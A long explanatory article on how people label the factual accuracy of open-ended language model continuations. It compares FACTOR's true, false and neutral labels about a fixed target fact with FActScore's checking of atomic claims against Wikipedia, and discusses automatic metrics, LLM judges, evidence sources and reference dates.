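# Human labelling of factual accuracy in open-ended language model text: true, false and neutral continuations

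## What annotators are asked to judge, and why

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It produces new text by picking one and repeating the step. The result usually reads well but sometimes gets facts wrong. In human labelling of factual accuracy, people read such text and record whether what it states is correct, following fixed instructions. Researchers use the labels to compare models and to check whether they can trust cheaper, automatic scores.

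Open-ended generation is the difficult case. The model receives an opening (the prefix) and writes the text that follows (the continuation), which can go in almost any plausible direction. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) distinguishes this from directed generation, such as translation or summarisation, where the output is a constrained transformation of the input.

In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) gave a large model the prefix "One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath." When the model always chose the most likely next word, it wrote an American Cancer Society estimate of new diagnoses and then repeated it. When it chose words partly at random, it wrote that oxygen masks are a popular treatment. A version with extra training for accuracy listed other symptoms, such as coughing and chest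 pain. An annotator with a list of lung cancer symptoms could use it to check only the last of these continuations.

### Why free text is hard to grade

A computer can grade a multiple-choice test by comparing letters. Short-answer questions need more care, but most of it can go into writing the questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 questions that each have a single indisputable answer. A question writer could not just ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right. The question had to specify a city or a company. A language model could then grade the answers. The researchers read 300 of the graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

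Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this sidesteps the open-endedness of language models, and they don't settle whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones. In a later study, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) had an OpenAI model, o3-mini-high, write five related questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. They checked the questions by hand and adjusted the faulty ones. They then asked 16 models the five questions on each topic, both separately and combined into one long query. Nearly every model did worse on the long query. Within the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first fact requested to 30.1% on the fifth. These were small models, of 1 to 12 billion parameters, so little can be inferred from the percentages about the best systems of 2026. But the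 study compared each model's short answers with its own long ones, and the gap is enough reason not to treat a short-answer score as a measure of accuracy in longer text.

With free text, unlike with SimpleQA, nobody knows beforehand which claims will appear, so nobody can prepare the answers. Lee and colleagues call locating the relevant knowledge the biggest challenge, and they limited the search to Wikipedia to keep it manageable. They also had to set aside continuations with nothing to check (their example is "I like eating apples!"). One verdict on a whole passage, or even on a sentence, is often too crude. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's short biographies mixed claims that Wikipedia supported with claims that it did not.

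### Factuality and faithfulness

An annotator also needs to know what the text has to agree with. Factuality is agreement with the world, or with a trusted source about it. Faithfulness is agreement with a particular document, usually the one the model had to work from. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still sorts model errors under these two headings.

Faithfulness to a source differs from factual accuracy whenever a text adds something true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), annotators examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article reported Zac Goldsmith's nomination for mayor of London, and a machine summary placed the election in 2016. The year is correct, but the detail is unfaithful because the article never mentions it. Annotators found 26.9% of the best system's summaries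 faithful, and including those whose additions were true raised the figure to 34.7%. Summaries written by BBC journalists were faithful less often, at 23.1%, because journalists add what they know, so the lower figure doesn't show that they were less accurate.

Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, still prefer the strict standard. They count only the supplied text as evidence because, they argue, a judgement about the "real world" depends on what the annotator knows and believes. That is reasonable for summaries, but a free continuation has no source document, so annotators have to judge its factuality instead. Since they cannot check a claim against the world directly, Min and colleagues ask whether a named knowledge source supports it, rather than whether it is true without qualification.

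Both kinds of annotator, then, may end up comparing one text with another, and what still separates them is how they treat silence. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write this down for questions that come with a short reference answer. Let R be the reference and c any claim in the model's answer:

- The answer fails on faithfulness if R does not support some c.
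- The answer fails on factual correctness if R contradicts some c, or if some c is a specific claim (a name, a date, a number) and is untrue.

A wrong answer or a right answer with a false detail added fails both tests, but a right answer with a true detail added fails only the first. For example, if the reference gives shortness of breath as a symptom of lung cancer and the model adds coughing, the answer fails the first test even though it contains no mistake.

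### Two ways to set the task

Annotation schemes for open-ended text fall into two groups. In one, the researchers choose a single target fact before the model writes anything. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) did this in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, the study known as FACTOR. One of their Wikipedia passages concerns a man named Donne, whose term as Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands began in 1982. The target fact is that he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu after that term. The model receives the passage up to "After completing his term, he" and continues it. An annotator labels the continuation true if it states the target fact, false if it contradicts that fact, and neutral if it does neither.

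The other family starts from whatever the model wrote. In FActScore, people split a biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and check each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the model agreed to write. The work is slow, and Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) distinguishes factual precision, which is how far evidence supports the claims a response makes, from factual recall, which is how far the response covers the facts it ought to contain. Claim-splitting measures precision, as does most work on long responses, according to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026).

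Min and colleagues concede that a model can raise its precision score by writing fewer facts or declining to answer. Muhlgay and colleagues add that precision tests the facts a model tends to produce, so common facts are overrepresented and different models are tested on different facts. Fixing the target fact solves this second problem, because researchers can choose an obscure fact and test every model on it.

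An annotator who judges only the target fact ignores everything else in the continuation. A continuation could get Donne's judgeship right, invent a wife and three children for him, and still be labelled true. In the FACTOR study, more than half of the continuations were neutral, meaning they neither supported nor contradicted their target fact. Muhlgay and colleagues left these out of the calculation, so the score measures how often the model is right about a chosen fact when it says something about that fact. This is narrower than recall, which counts an omission as a failure.

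Muhlgay and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, which seems right. Judging how much of a given response to believe requires splitting it into claims and checking them. Starting from a fixed fact is better for a controlled comparison of what two models will write about the same piece of knowledge. Claim-splitting does miss how the facts in a response relate to each other. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* objects that measures of both precision and recall treat an answer as a flat list of independent yes-or-no checks, without accounting for order or grouping.

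### Where the three labels come from

The labels true, false and neutral derive from natural language inference, a task in which a person or program reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides how the first bears on the second. The premise entails the hypothesis if it guarantees that the hypothesis is true, contradicts it if it guarantees that the hypothesis is false, and is neutral if it does neither. Entailment can hold in only one direction. In an example from a university lecture by O'Connor (2025), *Factuality*, the premise that an Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature entails the hypothesis that an Irishman won a Nobel prize, but not the reverse.

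Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the idea to about 2,500 online workers without jargon. Each worker saw a photograph's caption but not the photograph, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the researchers' examples were that there are animals outdoors (true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (possibly true) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (false).

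A fixed-fact scheme treats the continuation as the premise and the target fact as the hypothesis, whereas claim-checking treats the knowledge source as the premise and the model's claim as the hypothesis. In claim-checking, the three relations are usually called supported, refuted and not enough information, and *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) still uses these names. SimpleQA's grades of correct, incorrect and not attempted correspond closely to them. FActScore has no separate label for refuted claims, so it counts a claim as not supported whether Wikipedia contradicts it or omits it.

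The labels inherited an ambiguity from earlier work. Bowman and colleagues ask whether "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". It does if both sentences describe the same boat, and otherwise the pair is neutral. They removed most of this ambiguity from their data by tying both sentences to one photographed scene. A prefix removes some of it from a continuation by establishing who "he" is. But if the model writes that Donne became Chief Justice of Samoa, whether that contradicts the target fact still depends on whether he could have held both that post and the one in the target fact. Bowman's annotators also agreed least on the neutral label, at 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

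### Automatic scores, and why they need human labels

Labelling by hand is expensive enough that researchers would rather not do it. The cheapest substitute uses numbers the model already produces. The likelihood of a text is the probability the model assigns to it, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens (the words or word pieces) one after another. Perplexity turns this into an average over a large body of text:

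perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)),

where N is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. A perplexity of 7.4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts all of a text, including its grammar and style, so a wrong date, which is only a token or two, has little effect on it. Muhlgay and colleagues built a more direct test of factuality. For each true sentence, they made three slightly altered false versions and counted how often the model gave the true one the highest likelihood per token, a measure they call FACTOR accuracy. On Wikipedia text, the two measures ranked a pair of models in opposite orders. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had the better perplexity (7.4 against 7.6), while OPT-66B, with 66 billion, had the better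 FACTOR accuracy (57.7% against 53.5%). Neither measure could show which model would be more truthful in its own text, so the researchers had people label 1,200 continuations. The labels favoured OPT-66B.

Some automatic metrics score the generated text itself. Lee and colleagues used two: the share of names in a continuation that do not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article, and the share of continuations that a natural language inference model classifies as entailed by a retrieved Wikipedia sentence. Name-matching can miss false statements in which every name is correct, such as the sentence in FACTOR in which Donne declined the post of Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu.

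An LLM judge is a language model that receives the text, often a reference answer, and written instructions, and returns a label. It can read "declined" correctly and agree closely with people. The judge that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used matched a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. But a judge can apply the wrong standard without any sign that it is doing so. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instructions that leaned towards judging faithfulness. Its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (agreement between two labellers, corrected for chance), was between 0.02 and 0.31 depending on which model had written the answers. On one set of 300, it wrongly flagged 144 answers and missed no real errors. With instructions that distinguished absence from contradiction, kappa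 rose to between 0.62 and 0.78, compared with 0.81 between two people labelling independently.

GPT-5.4 was capable of the task, since it did well once the criterion was clear. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came close to the intended reading even under the first instructions. Without the human labels, the researchers would have had two strong judges that disagreed and no way to choose between them. This is the main reason human labels still serve as the reference. Even if model judges came to make fewer mistakes than people do, somebody would still have to decide what counts as correct and check that the model is applying that decision.

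*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used an automated count to find how many papers on long-form generation at ACL, a leading conference in the field, included human evaluation. The share fell from 66% in 2023 (192 of 289 papers) to 44% in 2025 (351 of 806). Researchers are also starting to use human judgement to check LLM judges, but their papers often omit how the human evaluation was done. Mei and colleagues read 284 recent papers by hand, looking for 20 basic details of the human evaluation, and more than half of the papers gave seven or fewer. Only about half included the guidelines that annotators had followed, and 46% reported how far the annotators agreed.

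## Choosing a target fact and sampling continuations

Muhlgay and colleagues took the target facts in the FACTOR study from an automatic test that paired true sentences with altered, false ones to score models without human readers. They later returned to some of these pairs to look for facts that people could judge, so the way they had made the pairs shaped what the annotators had to decide.

### Making the false versions

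The Wikipedia examples come from articles that were not in the training data of the tested models. One sentence of at least ten words from each article is the true completion, and the text before it is the prefix. The finished set has 2,994 examples.

The researchers used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, to write the false versions. Each had to contradict the original, be grammatical and change as few words as possible, because a model could otherwise reject a false sentence for its clumsy style. The researchers also wanted each false sentence to be internally consistent. If a couple married in 2010 and divorced in 2017, moving the divorce to 2019 tests a model's recall of the year, while moving it to 2009 tests only whether the model can tell that marriage comes before divorce.

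To vary the mistakes, Muhlgay and colleagues borrowed five error types from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a study of errors in machine-written summaries. An entity error is a wrong subject or object, a predicate error is a wrong verb, and a circumstance error is a wrong time, place or manner. In a coreference error, a pronoun or similar expression refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. A link error misstates how two events are connected, such as by reversing their order. The table applies all five to the sentence "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." The last column gives each type's share of a hand-checked sample from the Wikipedia set.

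| Error type | What the false version has instead | Opening words it shares with the original | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | became the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands | After completing his term, he became | 42.8% |
| Predicate | declined the position of Chief Justice | After completing his term, he | 25.4% |
| Circumstance | 1987 | After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in | 24.2% |
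| Coreference | her term, she | After completing | 4.4% |
| Link | Before | (none) | 3.2% |

Coreference and link errors are rare partly because few sentences allow them. A coreference error needs a pronoun, and a link error needs a linking word from a fixed list. Filtering also made coreference errors rarer. To pass the first filter, a candidate needed a probability above 0.6 of contradicting the original, according to a natural language inference model. That threshold would have removed 87.5% of the coreference candidates, so the researchers lowered it to 0.3 for this type, which still removed 75%. A second filter used a small language model, GPT-2, to remove sentences much less likely than the original. The researchers then kept three false versions per example, of different types where possible.

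They then checked 414 false versions, from 138 of the Wikipedia examples, by hand and found that 97.6% were non-factual, 94.0% fluent and 87.4% self-consistent. Self-consistency is the weakest result, since a model can reject a sentence that contradicts itself without knowing the fact. The entity error in the table has a similar flaw. The passage has just said that Donne was appointed Queen's Representative, and the sentence begins with the end of his term, so a reader who has never heard of Nauru could guess that he did not then take up the same post.

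### FACTOR accuracy

The automatic test scores each of the four completions by its log-likelihood per token. For a prefix t and a completion c that is |c| tokens long, this is

score(c) = log p(c | t) / |c|.

Dividing by the length keeps a completion from scoring lower only because it has more tokens. FACTOR accuracy is the percentage of examples on which the true completion scores highest, so guessing would give 25%.

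Many models scored well above 25% even though they had not been trained on the articles. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that the fact may have appeared in another article in the training data, or that the prefix may imply it. They did not separate the two cases. The difference matters when choosing target facts, because a fact implied by the prefix tests how well the model uses the passage and gives little evidence of what it learned in training.

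### From a false sentence to a labelled continuation

The annotation study used the pairs as follows:

1. Take a prefix, its true next sentence and one of the false versions.
2. Identify by hand the minimal fact, meaning the smallest factual claim that the alteration changes. When "became" turns into "declined the position of", the minimal fact is that Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu.
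3. Cut the sentence where the two versions diverge. In this case "After completing his term, he" remains.
4. Give the model the prefix and the remaining words, let it continue freely, and label the result against the minimal fact.

The false version itself never reaches the model at this stage. It serves only to pick out a fact and a place to stop.

The two models were GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B, which had nearly the same perplexity but differed by about four points in FACTOR accuracy. For each model, the researchers sorted pairs of one true and one false sentence into a right subset, where the model gave the true sentence the higher likelihood per token, and a wrong subset, where it did not. This is an easier test than FACTOR accuracy because the true sentence is compared with one false sentence instead of three, so guessing would succeed half the time.

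For each of two models, the researchers drew 100 examples from each of two subsets and sampled three continuations per example, giving 1,200 continuations. They discarded 14.5% because the output was malformed or the false version did not contradict the true one, which left just over 1,000.

Drawing equally from both subsets ensured enough cases where the model had preferred the false sentence, but the overall score must then be weighted to correct the imbalance. Because the subsets depend on the model, GPT-J and OPT-66B may not have continued the same 200 examples, so some of the difference between their scores could come from differences in the facts sampled. Using the same facts for both models would have prevented this.

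Three continuations of one opening also give less information than continuations of three different openings, since they all concern the same fact. The 300 continuations in each group cover 100 examples at most. Repeats do help to show whether a model gets a fact right reliably or only occasionally. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took eight responses to every item in WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. By repeatedly resampling their data, they found that eight were enough to estimate the share of items a model usually got right to within half a percentage point. This was practical because a language model graded the responses. With human annotators and a fixed budget, testing more facts would usually be better than collecting more continuations for each one.

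A study today might not be able to form the right and wrong subsets. Calderon and colleagues note that most proprietary models do not expose the likelihoods of individual tokens. Researchers can still label what such a model writes about a given fact, but they would have to select the facts another way.

### Who chooses the facts

Fixing the facts in advance keeps a model from selecting its own exam questions, and a small calculation gives an idea of how much that can matter. Suppose a model is left to choose, states something about fact i with frequency sᵢ, and is right with frequency aᵢ when it does. The share of its claims that are correct is then

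Σ sᵢaᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

so the facts it mentions most count most. Imagine a common fact that comes up in 90 responses and is right in 90% of them, and a rare one that comes up in 10 and is right in 40%. The model gets 85 of its 100 claims right. Testing both facts equally often would give 65%.

Models also differ in how many definite claims they make. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) split responses into units and labelled the checkable ones supported, unsupported or undecidable. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, had factual precision no better than the 70-billion version. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to its more subjective writing, which led to more undecidable units. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused notably more often than the other models, and a refusal contains no claims to check. These 2024 rankings are out of date, but any score based on a model's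 own claims will still partly reflect its style.

One remedy is to reward quantity as well as accuracy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and a form of recall, so a response scores highly only if it is both accurate and detailed. *Beyond Precision* explains that this form of recall divides the number of supported claims by a target number. This discourages short, safe answers, but the model can still reach the target with whichever facts are easiest for it to produce. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* calls a complete list of expected facts infeasible for open-domain text.

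*Beyond Precision* tries to build a list of important facts by extracting facts from retrieved documents, having a language model rate each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic, and keeping the highest-rated ones. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts a response covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list. FACTOR doesn't rank facts by importance. It accepts any sentence that is long enough and can be falsified, so a minor detail can count as much as a central one. That seems acceptable for comparing what models know, but less so for deciding whether an answer would satisfy a reader.

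Fixing the target facts gives researchers control over the test, but they can still choose the facts poorly. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and found that recall quality rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and with how well the training data cover the topic. Models fabricate at the bottom of the curve and have little left to gain at the top. Larger models improve mostly on obscure topics. Two models may therefore look equal on famous facts but very different on rare ones, and a single average hides this difference unless the researchers also report how common their facts were.

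The prefix also affects how difficult a fact is to produce. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most and least visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Given the original passage, Gemini 3 Pro could supply 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. They then asked about those facts in separate questions, without the passage and without letting the model reason first. It answered correctly for 84.6% of the popular facts and 63.3% of the rare ones. A FACTOR continuation starts from the original Wikipedia text, so its score may overstate how often a model would get the same fact right in another setting, especially if the fact is obscure.

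### Continuations that never reach the fact

A model that receives "After completing his term, he" can write that Donne retired, moved house or received an honour, and none of these need involve the target fact. Such neutral continuations waste labour and reintroduce the original bias. Once the researchers drop them, a fact that comes up in all three samples counts three times, a fact that comes up in one counts once, and a fact that never comes up isn't counted. The model still affects how much each fact counts, even though it no longer determines which facts are on the list.

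WikiProfile avoids most of this by using strict criteria for the opening. Calderon and colleagues cut each passage immediately before a name, date or similar item, and kept it only if a single answer fitted and was hard to guess. Of 33,709 candidates, 12,031 passed their checks. They also told the models to reply with the answer alone. Models trained for chat may still continue a sentence plausibly without stating the fact, so Calderon and colleagues added a second version of each item that ends in a direct question. Fewer than 5% of responses were only partly right or could not be graded.

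A drawback of permitting only one answer is that the model no longer writes freely. Calderon and colleagues wanted to know which facts a model has stored, and their design suits that question. Muhlgay and colleagues were studying what a model writes when nobody asks it for the fact, so removing the neutral continuations would have changed what they were measuring.

### The cut

Where the sentence is cut depends on which false version the researchers pair with the true one. The model continues from "he" if the false version contains the predicate error, and from "he became" if it contains the entity error. Both pairs can be used to test what post Donne took up, but including "became" makes the model much more likely to name an office and rules out a continuation in which he declines one.

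The other error types move the cut much further. With the circumstance error, the prompt already includes the statement that Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu, and the model only has to supply the year. The continuation is almost certain to include a date, so a neutral label is unlikely. With the link error, the two sentences differ from the first word, so the model starts a new sentence that could be about anything.

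*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives evidence that such small differences can matter. The researchers generated a text, went back to each position, substituted other likely tokens and let the model continue from there. At some positions, changing a single token led to a very different outcome. The model samples such a token only if the text is cut before it, since a later cut includes the token in the prompt.

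Muhlgay and colleagues report their labels by model and by subset, but not by error type. Their neutral rate therefore mixes openings that almost force a statement with openings that barely suggest one. A new study could report the rates by error type, or cut the text at the same point for every model and every version of a fact.

### The wording of the minimal fact

A person has to decide how much of the sentence belongs to the minimal fact. The study's wording for Donne includes both countries but leaves out the year. If a model wrote that he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1987, the continuation would be true under that wording. It would have been false if the researchers had started from the circumstance error, because the minimal fact would then have included 1985.

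If the model wrote only that he became Chief Justice of Nauru, the continuation would be correct but would state only half of the target fact. An annotator who requires the whole fact would label it neutral, while one who accepts a correct part would label it true. If the minimal fact had mentioned only Nauru, both would have labelled it true.

Sources differ in which of Donne's appointments they date. Scoop's *Sir Gaven Donne KBE* (2010), a press release issued after his death, states that he became Chief Justice of Nauru when his Cook Islands term ended in 1985, and mentions Tuvalu as an additional post without a date. An obituary from the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2010) puts both appointments in 1985. Because the target fact left out the year, annotators did not have to check these dates. Splitting the fact in two, one for each country, would also have avoided half-correct answers,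 but it would have required more labels.

For some alterations, the minimal fact is unclear. When "his term, he" becomes "her term, she", it might be that Donne was a man, or that the new Chief Justice was the person who had just left the Cook Islands. In one of the worked examples that Muhlgay and colleagues gave InstructGPT, the Pet Shop Boys change from a "known" band to an "unfamiliar" one. The fact is then that the band is well known, which few continuations would state and annotators could reasonably dispute.

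A careful protocol would fix the wording of the target fact before anyone sees the continuations, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the output, and would publish that wording with the labels. AI21 Labs, where the FACTOR researchers worked, released the benchmark sentences and scoring code. Its repository does not include the minimal facts or the 1,200 continuations, so outsiders cannot use it to relabel the text under a different wording and see how much the scores change.

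## Deciding whether a continuation is true or false

Once the researchers have fixed the wording of the target fact, an annotator reads the continuation and labels it true, false or neutral. Muhlgay and colleagues define the three labels in a single sentence, which is probably enough for most continuations. For the awkward ones, it helps to take the decision in four steps:

1. Find the passage that bears on the target fact.
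2. Settle what the passage asserts: about whom, about what time, and how firmly.
3. Compare the assertion with the evidence.
4. Assign the label.

When the target fact is fixed, the researchers already have the evidence in the Wikipedia sentence they took it from, so the annotator's main difficulty is working out what the model said. When annotators check every claim in a response, each claim is short and usually clear, but they have to search for the evidence themselves.

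### Seven constructed continuations

This table uses constructed continuations, rather than model output, to show where the decision gets difficult. Each follows the words "After completing his term, he", and the target fact is that Donne became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu.

| Continuation | Label | Is the whole statement accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| was made the top judge of two small Pacific states, Nauru and Tuvalu. | True | Yes |
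| became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1987. | True | No, the year was 1985 |
| became Chief Justice of Nauru. | Neutral, if the rule requires the whole fact | Yes |
| retired from public life. | False | No |
| may have gone on to serve as Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu. | Neutral, unless the rule ignores hedges | Yes, as far as it goes |
| became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu. In fact, he turned the post down. | False | No |
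| became Chief Justice of Samoa. | Neutral | No, his appointment there was in 1972 |

A person can easily recognise the paraphrase because they know that a country's top judge is its chief justice. A vaguer version, such as "a senior judge in the Pacific", would be neutral because it fits the target fact without stating it.

The wrong year does not affect the label, because the target fact does not include the year. A study that reports such labels should say that they measure accuracy only on the target facts, because readers could otherwise assume they cover everything the model wrote.

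A continuation that names only Nauru is partly true. Under the definitions from natural language inference, neutral fits better, because being Chief Justice of Nauru does not entail being Chief Justice of both countries. A more lenient rule would label it true, which would raise the score because neutral labels do not count towards it. Either rule works if the researchers write it down before labelling starts.

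The continuation "retired from public life" doesn't mention a court, so to label it false, the annotator has to assume that a chief justice is a public figure and work out when the retirement is meant to have happened. Donne did retire from the bench in 2001, but the opening words place the retirement right after his Cook Islands term, when he was in fact taking up his new post. If the model had written only that he "retired", the word could have meant that he left the Cook Islands job, and neutral would be the safer label. A reasonable test is whether an ordinary reader could believe both the continuation and the target fact without inventing a story to reconcile them.

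A hedged statement such as "may have gone on to serve" does not assert the fact, so the strict label is neutral. The same rule has to apply to "may have declined the post", so a model that hedges gets fewer false labels as well as fewer true ones. Labellers can instead label the claim inside the hedge and tick a separate box for the hedge. This takes little extra work and lets researchers calculate the score both ways.

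Annotators who stop reading at the first match will mislabel a continuation that states the target fact in its first sentence and later retracts it. The label should follow the final position, so this continuation is false. If a continuation contradicts itself without retracting anything, it has no final position, and the cleanest solution is to mark it as inconsistent and report the number of such cases. The length limit also matters, because cutting the retracted example after its first sentence would turn a false continuation into a true one.

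The Samoa continuation is wrong, but it is neutral because it doesn't contradict the target fact. According to that fact, Donne headed the courts of two countries, so he could have held the Samoa post as well.

### What the evidence is

All seven labels depend on the Wikipedia sentence behind the target fact being correct. Claim-checking depends in the same way on a much larger body of text. Min and colleagues count the facts that a chosen knowledge source supports, so the same response can get a different score with a different source, even if no annotator makes a mistake.

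*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) makes the same assumptions and tests newer models against the 2023 human labels, so any weakness in those labels carries over to later work.

Wikipedia meets the third assumption only approximately. Min and colleagues found that the text of one article gave 2009 as the year the Australian politician Tim Fischer became ambassador to the Holy See, while a table gave 2008. An annotator could therefore support or reject either year. Accounts also differ on whether Donne's Cook Islands term ended in 1984 or 1985, so the label for a target fact about that date would depend on which account the researchers had adopted.

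Wikipedia is also incomplete, particularly on obscure people. To see how much this mattered, Min and colleagues took 30 facts that annotators had labelled "not supported" in ChatGPT's biographies of rarely mentioned people, and searched the whole web for them. Three were correct, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Google Books listed but Wikipedia didn't. So "not supported" usually meant false or at least unverifiable, but with only 30 facts, the share of wrongly rejected ones could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

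Searching the open web finds more evidence but also brings in unreliable pages. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* describes a compromise used in a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims from model answers. Before searching, the researchers listed 1,397 web domains that outside institutions had already vetted, such as government sites, members of the national newspaper association and listed companies. They left out two fact-checking sites because an article there might give away the verdict. Every annotator of a claim saw the same set of up to ten pages and recorded the address and passage they based their judgement on. For a refuted claim, the annotator also marked the words that were wrong.

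Records of the passages annotators relied on are useful in any scheme. When two annotators disagree, these passages show whether they read different evidence or interpreted the same evidence differently, which the labels alone don't show.

### When the answer changes over time

A common difficulty is that a continuation can be true at one time and false at another. The Donne example avoids this because it describes an event, and it will always be true that he became Chief Justice of Nauru. A statement that he is Chief Justice, however, was true from 1985 to 2001 and is now false. Similarly, a continuation that named Daniel Fatiaki as the current Chief Justice was right in 2025 but has been wrong since January 2026, when Janmai Jay Udit took office.

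Claims whose truth can change need a reference time, the date at which the annotator judges them. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* gives the example "Alice is the CEO of Company X" with a reference time of January 2025. The label depends on who was CEO then, even if someone else has since taken over. Without a stated date, the label applies to whenever the annotator searched, which later users can't know. In the paper's benchmark, 46% of the 85 questions have answers that can change, for example because a company alters its policy. One of its claims, that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee, is refuted as of 15 February 2026, but that could change if Japan introduced a charge.

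The right date for judging whether a continuation is true depends on the purpose of the study. If the purpose is to find out whether people can rely on a model today, labellers should use today's date, even if the model's training data end earlier. To measure how well the model learned its training data, they should use a date before the data end, since the model could not have learned about later events.

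The knowledge source also needs a date. Min and colleagues used a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023, about when annotation finished, for the automatic version of their score. Using a fixed copy lets others repeat the check against the same text. Even names can go out of date. Nauru's parliament voted in May 2026 to rename the country Naoero, so annotators of new continuations may have to accept both names.

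### How the FActScore annotators worked

The published instructions for FActScore are detailed enough to show how annotators handled hard cases. Min and colleagues organised the work in three steps:

1. They asked three systems (InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a search engine combined with a language model) for a biography of each of 183 people, and set refusals aside.
2. Annotators divided each biography into atomic facts. InstructGPT supplied a draft, in which they split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%.
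3. Other annotators, freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test, labelled each fact supported, not supported or irrelevant, and corrected the text.

The label "irrelevant" covers facts that have nothing to do with the person and facts that depend on an earlier mistake. In one example, a biography wrongly names *Always* as Brad Johnson's first film, and the annotator marks that fact as "not supported". The biography is correct that Steven Spielberg directed *Always*, but the annotator marks this fact as "irrelevant" because a corrected biography would not mention the film at that point.

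Annotators had to read each fact within its sentence. In a sentence about Marie Curie winning the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at the Sorbonne, the fact "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" counts as supported only if she was there when she won. Annotators also had to judge each fact only on what it added to the one before. Suppose a biography contains the facts "He won the Grammy Award" and "He won the Grammy Award in 2013", but the man won an Academy Award in 2013 instead. The first fact is not supported, but the second is, because the year is right.

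That second label is strange on its own, since he never won a Grammy. The rule prevents one error from counting twice, but anyone who reuses the released facts without their sentences will find false statements labelled as supported. Other rules require more than literal truth. "Liz Taylor and Richard Burton divorced" is not supported unless the text also mentions that they remarried, because the bare statement misleads. Annotators also had to reject anything they knew to be true but could not find in Wikipedia.

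Under these rules, the continuation in which Donne becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1987 might split into three facts: the post in Nauru, the post in Tuvalu and the year. Two are supported, so it scores 67%. A strict judgement of the whole sentence would give it 0, while its FACTOR label is "true". None of these results is a mistake, because the methods measure different things.

Each batch held the three systems' biographies of one person and took about 25 minutes. The biographies averaged 26, 35 and 41 facts, so annotators spent only about 15 seconds on each fact, including time for correcting the text. Some facts appeared in more than one biography, which must have saved time. At $4 per biography, each fact cost between 10 and 15 cents. The Japanese benchmark cost about $7.50 per claim, with three annotators judging each claim against web pages, so the cost of a label depends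 heavily on how thoroughly people check it.

Min and colleagues later examined 30 randomly chosen facts from PerplexityAI that annotators had labelled not supported:

- For 13 of them, a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. In 10 of these the conflict came down to particular words, such as a wrong date or name.
- For 7, no single sentence settled the matter. The annotator had to read the whole page and conclude that it would have mentioned the fact if it were true. An example is a film missing from the page of an actress who was supposed to have appeared in it.
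- 5 were subjective, often because the system had copied a journalist's opinion from Wikipedia as if it were a fact.
- 1 was irrelevant to the person, and 1 came from a passage where Wikipedia contradicted itself.
- 3, or 10%, were annotation errors.

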